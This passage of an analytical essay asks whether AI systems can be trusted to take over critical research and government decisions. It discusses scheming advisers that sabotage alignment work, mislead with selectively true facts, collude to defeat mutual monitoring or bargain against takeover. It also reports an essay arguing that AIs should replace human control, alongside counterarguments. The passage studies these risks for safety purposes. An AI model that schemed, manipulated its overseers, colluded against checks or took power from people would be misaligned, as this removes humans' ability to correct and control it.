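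Carlsmith replies that the contrast between alignment and capabilities research is less sharp than it seems. Capabilities researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and make long-term plans. An AI that cheats on coding tests or flatters its users can mislead these researchers too. Companies want AI to cure diseases, design products and plan business strategy, so they have strong commercial reasons to get better at judging work that has no simple score. Alignment researchers could use the resulting methods.

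The open-ended research experiment gives his reply some support. The agent's worse paper, which scored 1 out of 6, was about detecting changes in data, which concerns how well AI models work rather than their goals. Agents made rapid progress on ten alignment failures where a score measured their progress. In these experiments, the agents' success seems to have depended more on having a measurable target than on whether the work was about alignment.

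Carlsmith also sees limits to this reply. If a training run meant to improve a model's capabilities fails, the company loses time and money but can try again. It might not get another chance after a mistaken safety assessment. Companies might also automate AI research long before they automate biology, so methods for judging less measurable work could arrive too late. And capabilities researchers rarely depend so heavily on conceptual judgements they can't test before acting. If they wrongly predict that a new model will write better code, testing it will reveal the mistake.

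Scheming makes the comparison with capabilities research much less reassuring. A scheming AI could do excellent work on capabilities and deliberately do worse work on alignment, so its success at capabilities research would be weak evidence about the quality of its alignment research. Science's good record is also less reassuring, because scientists have rarely had many colleagues trying to sabotage their field. Carlsmith therefore thinks people need higher standards when checking a possible schemer's work, and is more optimistic about getting useful experiments from one than useful conceptual research.

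Experimental work with a clear score can still have harmful effects that the score misses. A scheming adviser could propose a training method that makes the successor less sycophantic but also gives it the adviser's own goals. Chen and colleagues' rules would have made this harder, because the agents couldn't use their own outputs to train the target model. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have harmed capabilities that nobody measured. Staff could confirm the fall in sycophancy without trusting the adviser, but they would also have to find out what else the method had changed.

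## Can decisions on strategy and government be checked?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to accept a ten-year treaty that limits AI development. Each country that signs would cap the computing power it uses to train AI systems and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The government consults an AI adviser as capable as the company's. After a week's work, the adviser recommends accepting the treaty.

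Like conceptual research, this recommendation is hard to judge because nobody can test it before acting on it. The government will also find it hard to learn afterwards whether the advice was good.

### Why the outcome settles so little

The government can't repeat its decision on this treaty the way a researcher can repeat an experiment they doubt. It decides once, sees the results over a decade or more, and never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

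Suppose the adviser says that the treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over the ten years from 15% to 5%. The government signs and there is no catastrophe. The chance of this outcome was 95% if the adviser was right and 85% if the treaty made no difference. A minister who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the adviser was right at about 53%. It would typically take about 60 such treaties, each with its own ten years, to raise that chance to 95%.

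People also disagree about what counts as success. One minister might care most about avoiding a catastrophe, and another about the medicines that slower AI progress would delay. They could agree on every consequence of the treaty and still disagree about whether it was worth signing. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called such social problems "wicked" and argued that policies on them "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* explains that a solution has consequences over a practically unlimited period, and later harms might outweigh all the benefits so far.

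Officials can still check some of the advice. They can read the treaty's text, ask engineers whether inspectors could spot a hidden data centre, and wait to see whether a rival's parliament ratifies the treaty when the adviser said it would. They can't check the overall judgement this way.

### Advising, deciding and carrying out

How much people can check also depends on whether the AI advises on the treaty, decides on it or carries it out.

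If an AI only advises, ministers can check its figures, consult other experts, take their time and refuse. Checking is most useful at this stage because nothing irreversible has happened yet. But if ministers accept 99 recommendations out of 100 and can't say what would make them reject one, the AI is in practice making the decisions.

If the government authorises the AI to decide, a treaty can take effect without anyone having understood the case for it. People can still set limits in advance, such as forbidding the AI to accept any treaty that lasts longer than ten years, which is easy to check. They can also overrule the AI later, but by then other countries may have changed their plans because of the signature, and withdrawing could do harm.

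Carrying out the treaty involves many small actions, and people can check some of them very well. An inspector can count the chips in a hall, for instance. But an AI that compares chip deliveries and electricity use across thousands of sites will have to decide which discrepancies are bookkeeping errors and which might be secret training runs. People have time to review only some of these decisions. The government will use the inspection results to judge whether the treaty is working. If the same AI runs the inspections and advises the government, a mistake or a lie in either job will affect the other.

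### Steering a decision with true statements

The adviser could mislead the government without saying anything false. Suppose there are 40 relevant facts, 20 for the treaty and 20 against. The adviser's briefing includes 12 of those in favour and four of those against, and a fact-checker confirms all 16. If each fact in favour doubles the odds that the treaty is a good idea and each fact against halves them, all 40 facts together would not change the odds, but the briefing multiplies them by 256.

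A careful reader would allow for the adviser having been selective. How much to allow depends on what the reader thinks the adviser is trying to do, and the reader can't establish the adviser's aim from the briefing.

Framing works in a similar way. The adviser could say that the treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by two-thirds. Or it could say that the country would probably avoid catastrophe either way, with a 95% chance if it signs and an 85% chance if it doesn't. Both statements describe the same risks, but a minister might react to them very differently. The adviser could also compare the treaty only with doing nothing, and never mention a two-year version that most of the cabinet would have preferred.

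The government can have a separate team prepare the case against signing. It can also tell another copy of the adviser to argue against the treaty and see which facts appear only in its argument. These checks should work well against ordinary one-sidedness, but they work much less well if both copies are scheming or if the missing fact comes from a simulation that only the adviser ran.

### How persuasive is AI?

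The adviser may also be exceptionally persuasive, and the minister has to judge its case while talking to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders shifted opinion by about 13 points.

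| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They improved so little that it could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

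AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. The AIs wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

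A minister might be much harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid volunteers without staff to check anything. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The researchers also told the AIs to persuade, whereas a government would presumably ask its adviser for a balanced assessment. But if the adviser were trying to bring about a particular decision, the fact that the minister was convinced would be poor evidence that the decision was right. A rule that a human must approve the treaty protects the government only if that person can judge the advice by something other than how convincing it seems.

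The study also suggests some precautions. The government could limit the adviser to short written answers, although the AIs restricted in this way were still as persuasive as coached champion debaters. It could also wait before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister may have only a week, and they didn't measure how much the effect fades in that time.

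### When is it reasonable to rely on an expert?

Ministers already depend on experts whose work they can't check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this can be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a conclusion, without being able to assess or even understand them. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in it. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

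On this view, the minister could reasonably follow the adviser without understanding the full case for the treaty. Hardwig goes further, claiming that a layperson in this position has no evidence for the conclusion itself. Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Either way, the minister would still be relying on reasons to believe the adviser.

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert they think is biased or dishonest. He points out that bias and dishonesty matter less among experts, who can test a colleague's arguments and find the mistakes. This supports the case for positive trust in AI. While a government's analysts are about as capable as its AI adviser, they can discover bad advice by examining it. Once the adviser is far more capable than the analysts, they are laypeople too, and its motives matter much more.

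Having no reason to suspect an AI adviser isn't enough to justify trusting it. Guerrero notes in *Living with Ignorance* that lacking good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity is different from having good grounds to distrust it. A government that has never looked for signs of scheming may have no good grounds for either trust or distrust.

### Choosing between experts who are copies of one model

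Suppose the government wants a second opinion and asks nine more copies of the AI adviser. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree. Some of these sources are much weaker when the experts are copies of one model.

| Source of evidence | How it helps with human experts | What survives with copies |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who can't | Copies have the same abilities, so a one-sided debate may show which case is stronger, but they may all miss the same objection |
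| Agreement among experts | Others who reached the same view at least partly independently make it more credible | Agreement can rule out random slips but not shared errors |
| Appraisals by other experts, including qualifications | People who know the field can vouch for an expert's ability | This helps if the appraisers are people or a different model |
| Interests and biases | A novice can give less weight to an expert who stands to gain | People can examine the developer's interests, but all the copies would share any hidden goal |
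| Past record | A novice can see how often an expert has been right | One copy's record is good evidence about the others, on questions whose answers people eventually learn |

Agreement between advisers is the check that loses the most value when the advisers are copies of the same AI. Suppose an adviser recommends accepting 80% of good treaties and 20% of bad ones. Its recommendation to accept a treaty multiplies the odds that the treaty is good by four. If a second, independent expert with the same accuracy agrees, the odds are 16 times what they were at the start. If the second expert is a copy that always agrees with the first, the odds stay at four times their starting value, even with nine such copies.

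Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement can be uninformative even if that expert isn't a perfect copy of the first. The second might agree with the first only 80% of the time. But if it is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong, its agreement gives no further evidence that the first is right.

Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle, that opinions which aren't independent should count only once, is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose a leader carefully, since that choice might be some evidence that the leader is reliable. This exception doesn't apply to copies of a model, which made no such choice. Their answers do vary a little, though, so asking ten copies can still catch a slip that only one made.

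Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a review of studies of new cancer drugs. In that review, 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company that built the adviser might lose a lot of money under a treaty that limits AI, or gain if the treaty held back its competitors. The government can find out about these interests without knowing anything about the model's own goals, and they should count against taking the company's word that the adviser is neutral.

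Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Most people couldn't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on the day could see whether the prediction was right. The adviser could build a similar record by predicting votes, chip shipments and rival governments' announcements. Because the adviser's copies share the same abilities, the government could collect thousands of results within months, far more than from any human diplomat.

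There is no such day for the treaty. A good record on votes and shipments would be evidence that the adviser understands politics, but a scheming adviser would want one too. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical about whether novices can solve this problem.

The government would do better to consult models from several developers, and to have human experts write down their views before reading the AI advice. These models may still have learned from much of the same material, so the government would also want to know how often they make the same mistakes.

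### The case for letting AI decide

Some people think AI should eventually make these decisions even if humans want to keep making them. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that this would be much better than permanent human control. The research organisation Forethought published the essay as a personal guest post by the pseudonymous blogger, who wrote it as a visiting scholar there.

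The main argument is that AIs could make better decisions than people. They could become wiser and more virtuous, and they could act fast enough to handle crises that human governments couldn't. Human societies have repeatedly made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery and persecution, and ours is probably making some too. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore AI advice that requires uncomfortable changes, so consulting AI wouldn't be enough. The essay compares a human veto over a superior AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

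The essay is enthusiastic about a handover, but its conditions still require positive trust. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences, remain willing to change their minds for good reasons, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that people will be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, partly because a misaligned superintelligence would probably have killed or disempowered everyone, so survival would show that it was aligned. That evidence would arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to hand over power.

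There is also an objection about *political legitimacy*, which concerns whether those who make a decision have the right to make it. Citizens might reasonably object to an AI's signing the treaty for them even if it chose well. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies:

- Digital minds, meaning AIs with experiences that matter morally, could eventually vastly outnumber humans. Keeping all power with humans would disenfranchise them, and giving them political rights would lead to a handover by ordinary liberal principles.
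- Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe.
- Democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. People already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and few object to denying children the vote.

The essay adds that, after an early handover, humans should ideally have a legal process for taking power back. To prevent any one company from taking power, governments could wait to act until leading models from rival developers agreed on a plan. How well this safeguard worked would depend on how independent the models were.

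### The case for keeping value judgements with people

The chess comparison works because everyone agrees on what it means to win. People disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe, and Rittel and Webber would deny that there is a correct answer for an AI to find. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there are no moral facts, AIs could still work out a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. But people would then have to trust the AI's account of what they would think, which would be even harder to check than its forecasts.

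The comparison with elected representatives also leaves out voters' power to remove a government over a bad treaty without having to prove that the treaty was bad. A legal process for taking power back from AIs would provide a similar check, but only if the AIs obeyed it even when they thought the humans were wrong.

If AIs had political rights, a developer able to create a million voters overnight could win an election, though the essay does call for tight regulation of who may create AIs. The argument from numbers also depends on whether digital minds can have experiences, which nobody knows how to establish. If they can, and there will be billions of them for every human, their interests are a strong reason not to leave every decision to people who may ignore them. But a government could recognise those interests in law without letting AIs decide on the treaty.

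In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt takes a position between these views. AI systems would manage the risks and choose the strategy, but people or a human-run institution could still correct them, and people would still make the long-run decisions about values. Greenblatt expects the AIs to buy time for safety work by coordinating with foreign rivals and advocating policies, which could include promoting a treaty like this one.

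This would preserve an important check, because an institution that can't evaluate the treaty could still order the AI to stop carrying it out. But it would need some reason to give that order, and much of its information might come from the AI. It would also need the AI to obey, which people can't enforce once they have given up control. So they would need good grounds to believe that the AI was willing to accept correction.

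The treaty also shows how hard it can be to separate risk management from values. Suppose the cabinet decides, after a public debate, that it would accept a five-year delay in medical progress if this reduced the risk of catastrophe by at least four percentage points. The adviser estimates that the treaty would reduce the risk by ten points, and the cabinet signs. If the true figure is two, the cabinet has accepted a treaty that it would have rejected had it known this, even though it made the value judgement itself.

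## Can other safeguards carry a handover if scheming has not been ruled out?

The cabinet couldn't check the adviser's estimate of what the treaty would do, but it might have had other reasons to rely on the estimate. For example, rival AI systems could have been watching the adviser, or the adviser could have expected a reward for being accurate. If safeguards like these were good enough, a government or company could hand over critical work without first finding out whether its AI was scheming. The argument for positive trust depends on its fourth premise, that no such safeguard is good enough.

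Safety researchers have proposed four grounds for a handover:

1. The AI systems are roughly aligned, and will stay so until they finish the task.
2. Checks that AI systems run on one another will hold even if the systems are misaligned.
3. AI systems have already done so much supervised research on the decision that more study by people would add little.
4. The systems have incentives to behave as safely as people would.

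Only the claim of rough alignment is directly about what the systems are trying to do. It amounts to positive trust, and a developer would have to support it with tests and with evidence from inside the systems. The other grounds seem to offer safety without that evidence.

None of the four requires perfection. The AI is compared with the people who would otherwise stay in charge, and people make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes take bribes.

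### AI systems that check one another

When people can no longer keep up, a company could have some AI systems do the work, others review it, and others test the reviewers. It would arrange their roles so that serious harm required several systems to misbehave at about the same time, and any system that did its job would raise an alarm.

In principle, other safeguards could carry a handover even if every AI system disliked the arrangement. A widely hated ruler can stay in power for years because anyone who wants to organise a revolt has to guess who would join and who would inform. A company also has far more control over its AI systems than a dictator has over people. It can record everything the systems write, restrict their communication, and replace any that act suspiciously.

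But the overseers have to act independently. Suppose four of them review the adviser's work, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to cover for it. If those chances are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that all four would. If there is also a 5% chance that their shared training gave all four the adviser's hidden goal, the figure rises to about 5%. The company could train the overseers differently, but it would then need evidence that the training had produced different goals.

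That is still a weaker requirement than positive trust in every system. The company doesn't have to know that any particular overseer is aligned, only that the overseers are unlikely to all fail together. But it does have to know something about their motives, and it can't learn that from the number of overseers alone.

The checks also have to keep working after people stop watching. A full rehearsal of several years of research would be very expensive, so the AI systems would have to keep testing their own checks as they worked. Each test would be meant to show that the systems would carry out the next one honestly. If each weekly test had an independent 1% chance of failing without anyone noticing, the chance of a year without such a failure would be about 59%. After one unnoticed failure, the company would have little reason to believe later results.

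Supporters can reply that AI-run checks only have to last until the systems have built a better-aligned successor. But then systems that might be scheming would be doing the alignment research, which is some of the hardest work to check.

### Drexler's case for using systems nobody trusts

The engineer Eric Drexler made a broader case for relying on structure in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks an organisation can divide even superhuman abilities among many limited jobs, and that it is a mistake to imagine advanced AI as one mind with plans of its own. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of the report, describes how this might work. AI models would compete to propose plans and criticise them. People would choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised systems would carry out small tasks within a budget and schedule, while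 others monitored the results and reported to people.

The obvious worry is that the systems would collude. Drexler argues that developers can make this very difficult, and lists conditions on both sides.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Plans that still work if some systems refuse to join | Plans that fail if even one refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
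| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that other systems can observe | Single decisions that reveal little |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Little knowledge of the wider situation |

Developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. For example, varied proposals tend to produce better answers, and varied critics find more mistakes. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of this approach, concludes, "More trust is justified, yet less is required." On this view, more trust is justified because training rewards AI models for doing tasks well, whereas evolution shaped animals to survive, so a capable system need not have a drive for self-preservation.

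Critics reply that systems much smarter than people would notice if they could all do better by cooperating. Even two systems that wanted to use the world's resources differently might both prefer splitting them to leaving people in charge. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the other would do. Designers could wrongly believe that they had made cooperation unattractive, because they would be trying to outthink systems more capable than themselves.

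*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls the claim that unaligned systems will *inevitably* collude ill-founded. This seems right, and the critics have no proof that every set of systems would manage to collude. But a company planning a handover needs to know that collusion is very unlikely, which is a much stronger claim. Large, varied groups of narrow systems probably have a better chance of avoiding collusion than a pair of very capable ones, but nobody can yet test this with systems far more capable than people.

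Some critical work also seems to need conditions from the left-hand column. A months-long AI research programme, for example, involves repeated decisions and requires the systems to see one another's results. A developer could break the programme into small, separate jobs, but something would still have to decide which jobs to do and combine the answers.

Hard-to-check tasks are a problem even if the AIs don't collude. Suppose ten models each propose a treaty and ten more attack the proposals. The minister now has 20 expert arguments to judge instead of one. If she can't tell which objections are serious, the competition won't help her choose a treaty, and she will have to follow whichever AI sounds most convincing or trust another AI to choose.

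In Drexler's arrangement, people still choose the plans, so he isn't proposing a full handover. He also expects each system to be at least partly aligned, since he writes of "leveraging imperfect alignment achieved at the level of individual systems". This arrangement could make imperfect systems much safer to use, but he doesn't claim that it makes their motives irrelevant.

### Using a weaker AI that people trust

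A company could use an overseer that it already has good reason to trust, instead of relying on overseers to restrain one another. This might be an earlier, weaker model. People can judge more of a weaker model's work, and Greenblatt expects less capable models to be less likely to scheme.

The Redwood Research essay on deference argues that an approach based mostly on precautions probably couldn't support full deference, because the AI systems would be doing crucial work that is extremely hard to check. It allows for a possible exception in which aligned AI systems of roughly human ability oversee a superhuman one. Without such overseers, the essay argues, even a strategy that relies only partly on precautions probably wouldn't be robust enough.

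Return to the successor with a 30% chance of scheming. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its overseer is also scheming and would let it do anything, and that an honest overseer stops 90% of attempts. Then:

*risk = 0.3 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 3.5%*

This risk is far lower than 30%. The company has also replaced a difficult question about the successor's motives with an easier one about the overseer's. But even if the company were certain that the overseer was honest, the risk would fall only to 3%, because an honest overseer can still fail to stop the successor. If the successor improved until the overseer stopped only half of its attempts, the risk would be about 15%.

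Engels and colleagues' oversight games suggest that this kind of decline is a real danger, so a trusted overseer works best when the gap in ability is small. If the company bridges a large gap with a series of increasingly capable overseers, it has to trust each new one.

### When more study by people would add little

While its precautions still work, the company could also ask a group of AIs to investigate whether it should hand its critical work over to the successor. The AIs would run the experiments and consider the objections that the company's staff would get to if they had several more years. If the AIs do this faithfully, the staff have little to gain by repeating it.

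Without reading all the research, the staff could raise an objection, look for it in the records, and see whether the AI researchers had considered it and run a suitable experiment. Suppose they did this for 200 objections. If the AI researchers had neglected 2% of the objections the staff might raise, the chance of the staff finding a good answer every time would be only about 1.8%. Finding one every time would therefore be strong evidence of thorough work, and the staff could collect it within weeks.

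Staff review of an AI researcher's work covers only the objections that staff can think of. An AI that wanted a particular conclusion could pursue every familiar line of inquiry and leave out a promising one that no human had suggested. Its records could also be incomplete, or could describe an experiment accurately but give a bad reason for choosing it. Automatic logs and planted examples of sabotage would make the records more reliable, though a capable schemer might hide its own sabotage better than staff hid the planted examples.

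Even perfectly faithful records might not justify a handover. More study can stop being useful because the researchers have answered the question, or because nobody knows how to answer it. Suppose that, after the equivalent of ten years' work, the researchers still think there is a 10% chance the successor is scheming, and nobody has any ideas for improving the estimate. Further human study would add little, but a 10% chance might still be far too high.

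This ground therefore still requires trust in the AI systems that did the research, or very good ways of checking them. That requirement can be easier to meet, because those systems may be weaker than the successor and people supervise them while they work. The company gets indirect evidence for positive trust if the systems report that the successor is probably aligned, but not if they report only that people can't find out any more.

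### Asking the AI whether to trust it

A simpler plan is to ask the successor. By then it may understand AI better than anyone at the company, and it might know about weaknesses the staff would never think to test for.

If the company asked the AI whether to trust it, the answer would be very poor evidence about scheming. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that the AI is scheming. A schemer would always say yes, while an honest system would say yes 80% of the time and otherwise admit to serious doubts. A yes would therefore raise the chance of scheming slightly, to about 12%. Asking a hundred times wouldn't help, because a schemer would give the same answer each time.

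A warning from the system that it isn't ready would be more informative, and the company should take it seriously, particularly if the system explains how to confirm the problem. But the staff couldn't treat such a warning as proof of honesty, since a schemer that knew they did would have a reason to give one.

The successor could also propose a test for the staff to run. If they understand why a schemer would probably fail it, a pass is evidence that doesn't depend on the successor's word. If they have already established by other means that the successor isn't scheming, its opinion becomes much more valuable. An honest system could tell them which tasks it does badly or which risks they have overlooked.

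### Would a misaligned AI keep a bargain?

Most employees do their jobs well without anyone proving that they care about the company's aims. They want pay and a good reputation, and they expect to live reasonably well if nothing dramatic happens. An AI system might have no such reasons to behave. It may get nothing for its work, and the company may be planning to replace it in six months. Developers could try to give it a reason by offering rewards.

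Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal in which the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and help make later systems safe. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI and the trustees could then spend the money on anything that wasn't harmful.

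This could appeal to a system that is too weak to take over. Suppose an AI values resources in direct proportion to how much it gets, and would get nothing if it refused the deal and failed to take over. It should then accept if:

*chance that people keep the promise × share of resources offered > chance of a successful takeover*

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that people will keep a promise to give it a share of what it could gain by taking over. If its chance of taking over is 1%, any share above 5% makes the deal better for it than an attempt. If its chance is 30%, even a promise of everything is too little.

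Some AIs would settle for much less. An AI that could get all it wanted from a thousandth of the world's resources should accept that share whenever it thought it was more likely to receive it than to succeed at a takeover. But the company doesn't know what its AI wants, and an AI with unlimited ambitions would be harder to satisfy.

These calculations are much less favourable at a handover. The Redwood Research essay focuses on AI systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its guess is that a misaligned system's chances would improve drastically once it could fully automate AI research and development, which is roughly when a company would consider handing over its critical work. If the successor had a 90% chance of gaining control, even one with very modest wants would have to be more than 90% sure of being paid to accept a deal.

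The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because people have so much control over them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains that developers can train an AI to believe false things or show it invented evidence. The AI can't own property in the ordinary legal sense, so somebody could later take its money. The people who made the promise might lose their jobs or change their minds.

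The taxonomy gives a fairly optimistic view of some of these problems. An AI that does advanced AI research would probably know how hard various kinds of evidence are to fake, and the company could pay it immediately in a form that nobody could take back. But the company may also need to be good at deceiving its AI, because safety tests work better if the AI can't tell them from real use. As the company gets better at building convincing fakes, its AI has less reason to believe a genuine offer.

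The company also has to believe the AI's promise. It can quickly verify some things, such as a demonstration that the AI had been hiding an ability. At a handover, though, the AI would mainly be offering hard-to-check work and a promise not to take power. The company might not be able to verify either until much later, and an AI that had taken power would no longer need the payment. The Redwood Research essay replies that a deal gives the AI a stake in a future that people control. That gives the AI a good reason to cooperate only if it values the stake more than what it could gain by breaking the deal.

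Deals may do more good before a handover, by revealing which systems are misaligned. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the adviser is scheming, and a schemer would accept an offer to confess half the time. If an honest system never confesses and the adviser says nothing, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 18%. If it confesses and can prove it, the company learns that it shouldn't rely on the adviser. Either way, the deal helps the company learn about the adviser's motives, which still matter.

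### Staff whose motives nobody has proved

Demanding so much evidence about AI may seem unfair when companies give dangerous work to people whose good intentions they can't prove. A laboratory may vet its staff and watch for odd behaviour, but it never establishes that a particular researcher isn't planning sabotage. If a handover only has to be as safe as leaving people in charge, perhaps it needs no more evidence about the AI than a laboratory has about its staff.

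The comparison shows that certainty is the wrong standard. But human institutions benefit from differences between people as well as from vetting. Suppose a company has 100 staff, each with an independent 1% chance of being a saboteur. The chance that it has at least one saboteur is 63%, but the chance that it has ten or more is less than one in ten million, so the rest of the staff can usually limit the damage.

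Now suppose the company replaces them with 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of scheming. There is a 99% chance that the company has no saboteurs and a 1% chance that it has 100. The average number of saboteurs is one in both cases, but the copies are much more likely to fail in a way that nobody inside the company can stop. In practice, the contrast is less extreme, because copies might behave somewhat differently from one another and human colleagues might influence each other.

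People have long experience of judging other people, and a human saboteur needs sleep, fears prison, and can't do a thousand jobs at once. They have no comparable experience with a new AI model, and after a handover the people who might have restrained it no longer can. A company can therefore accept unproven motives in its staff and still reasonably ask for stronger evidence about an AI that is replacing nearly all of them.

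### What it means to resolve the question

Carlsmith describes three ways to automate alignment research when scheming is possible. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get safe and useful research even from schemers. A company that takes either of the first two routes has to determine whether its system is scheming. The third route is meant to work without an answer, but it relies on the kind of checking that people can no longer do by the time of a handover.

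To resolve the question, the company needs good grounds for thinking that the chance of this particular system scheming is low enough for the particular task. How low depends on how much harm the system could do and how well the other safeguards would work if it tried. The company can't reach certainty, and it doesn't need a general theory of why AI systems scheme.

With a 0.1% limit on the risk of catastrophe, the tolerable chance of scheming is:

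| Chance that a schemer would succeed despite the other safeguards | Highest acceptable chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

The other safeguards are worth having. If AI overseers, incentives and a trusted weaker model together cut a schemer's chance of success from 90% to 5%, the company could tolerate a chance of scheming about 18 times higher, but it would still need to get that chance down to 2%.

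In the last row, the company needs no positive trust in the system, but its safeguards have to succeed 999 times out of 1,000 in stopping a system that is certain to be scheming. Mutual checking might achieve this if the overseers were independent, and a trusted overseer might if the successor were only slightly more capable than the overseer. Either way, the company would need good evidence about the overseers' motives. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that the company must always trust the system doing the work, but it is much more plausible if the company can place some of its trust in other AI systems.

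The company also has to reassess whether the risk of scheming is acceptable when the system or the task changes. A 2% chance of scheming might be acceptable for summarising log files, where a schemer could do little damage, but far too high for deciding whether to build the system's successor. If the company retrains the system, the old estimate may no longer apply, even for summarising log files.

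## What evidence would justify trusting an AI, and how much is needed?

A company that wants to say its successor has a 2% chance of scheming, or a 0.11% chance, needs evidence for the number. One way to make the problem easier is to compare the AI with the people who would otherwise do the work. A handover then has to meet two conditions:

- The *capability condition*: the AI is better than the people it replaces at everything that matters for the work, including judgement and spotting its own mistakes.
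- The *trust condition*: the AI is about as safe as it appears to be in tests, and it stays at least as safe as those people until it finishes the work.

The company can test the adviser's capability much as it would test a job applicant's. Staff can question the adviser at length, use it on real projects for a few months, and see how often they need to correct it.

The trust condition is harder to establish. Suppose everyone at the company agrees that the adviser is the most careful and honest colleague they have ever had. They have learned how it behaves when they can see what it does, but they still need to know whether it will behave the same way when they can't.

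Comparing an AI with people can also set the standard too low. If tired reviewers have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous successor and the AI adviser has an 8% chance, the adviser is safer, but the company should probably let neither decide yet.

### Why scheming comes first

In the Redwood Research essay on deference, Greenblatt suggests gathering the evidence in this order:

1. Rule out anything that would make tests of the AI's behaviour badly misleading.
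2. Build tests of its abilities and its alignment.
3. Improve its results without merely fitting it to the tests.

Scheming is the main concern in the first step, but there are others. An attacker might have tampered with the training data, or might later feed the AI a text that takes it over and spreads from copy to copy. The AI might behave differently in tests than in real work, without meaning to deceive anyone, because the tests look so unlike the work. Some problems might appear only after months of work, or only when thousands of copies work together.

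Suppose the company skips the first step. The adviser flatters staff in 30% of tests, so the company retrains it until the figure is 1%. If the adviser isn't scheming, the retraining has probably made it more honest. If it is scheming, the retraining may only have shown it what the company tests for. The company would see the same test results in both cases.

The steps can overlap. Greenblatt would start building and using tests before anyone had ruled out scheming, because the AI might not be scheming, and even if it was, some of the results might still be useful. If the AI clearly was scheming, he would move effort from these tests to eliminating the scheming.

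His essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so it doesn't resolve the hardest step. To complete the first step, the company needs evidence that would be difficult for a schemer to fake. The ordinary tests from the second step aren't enough on their own, because a schemer would try to pass them.

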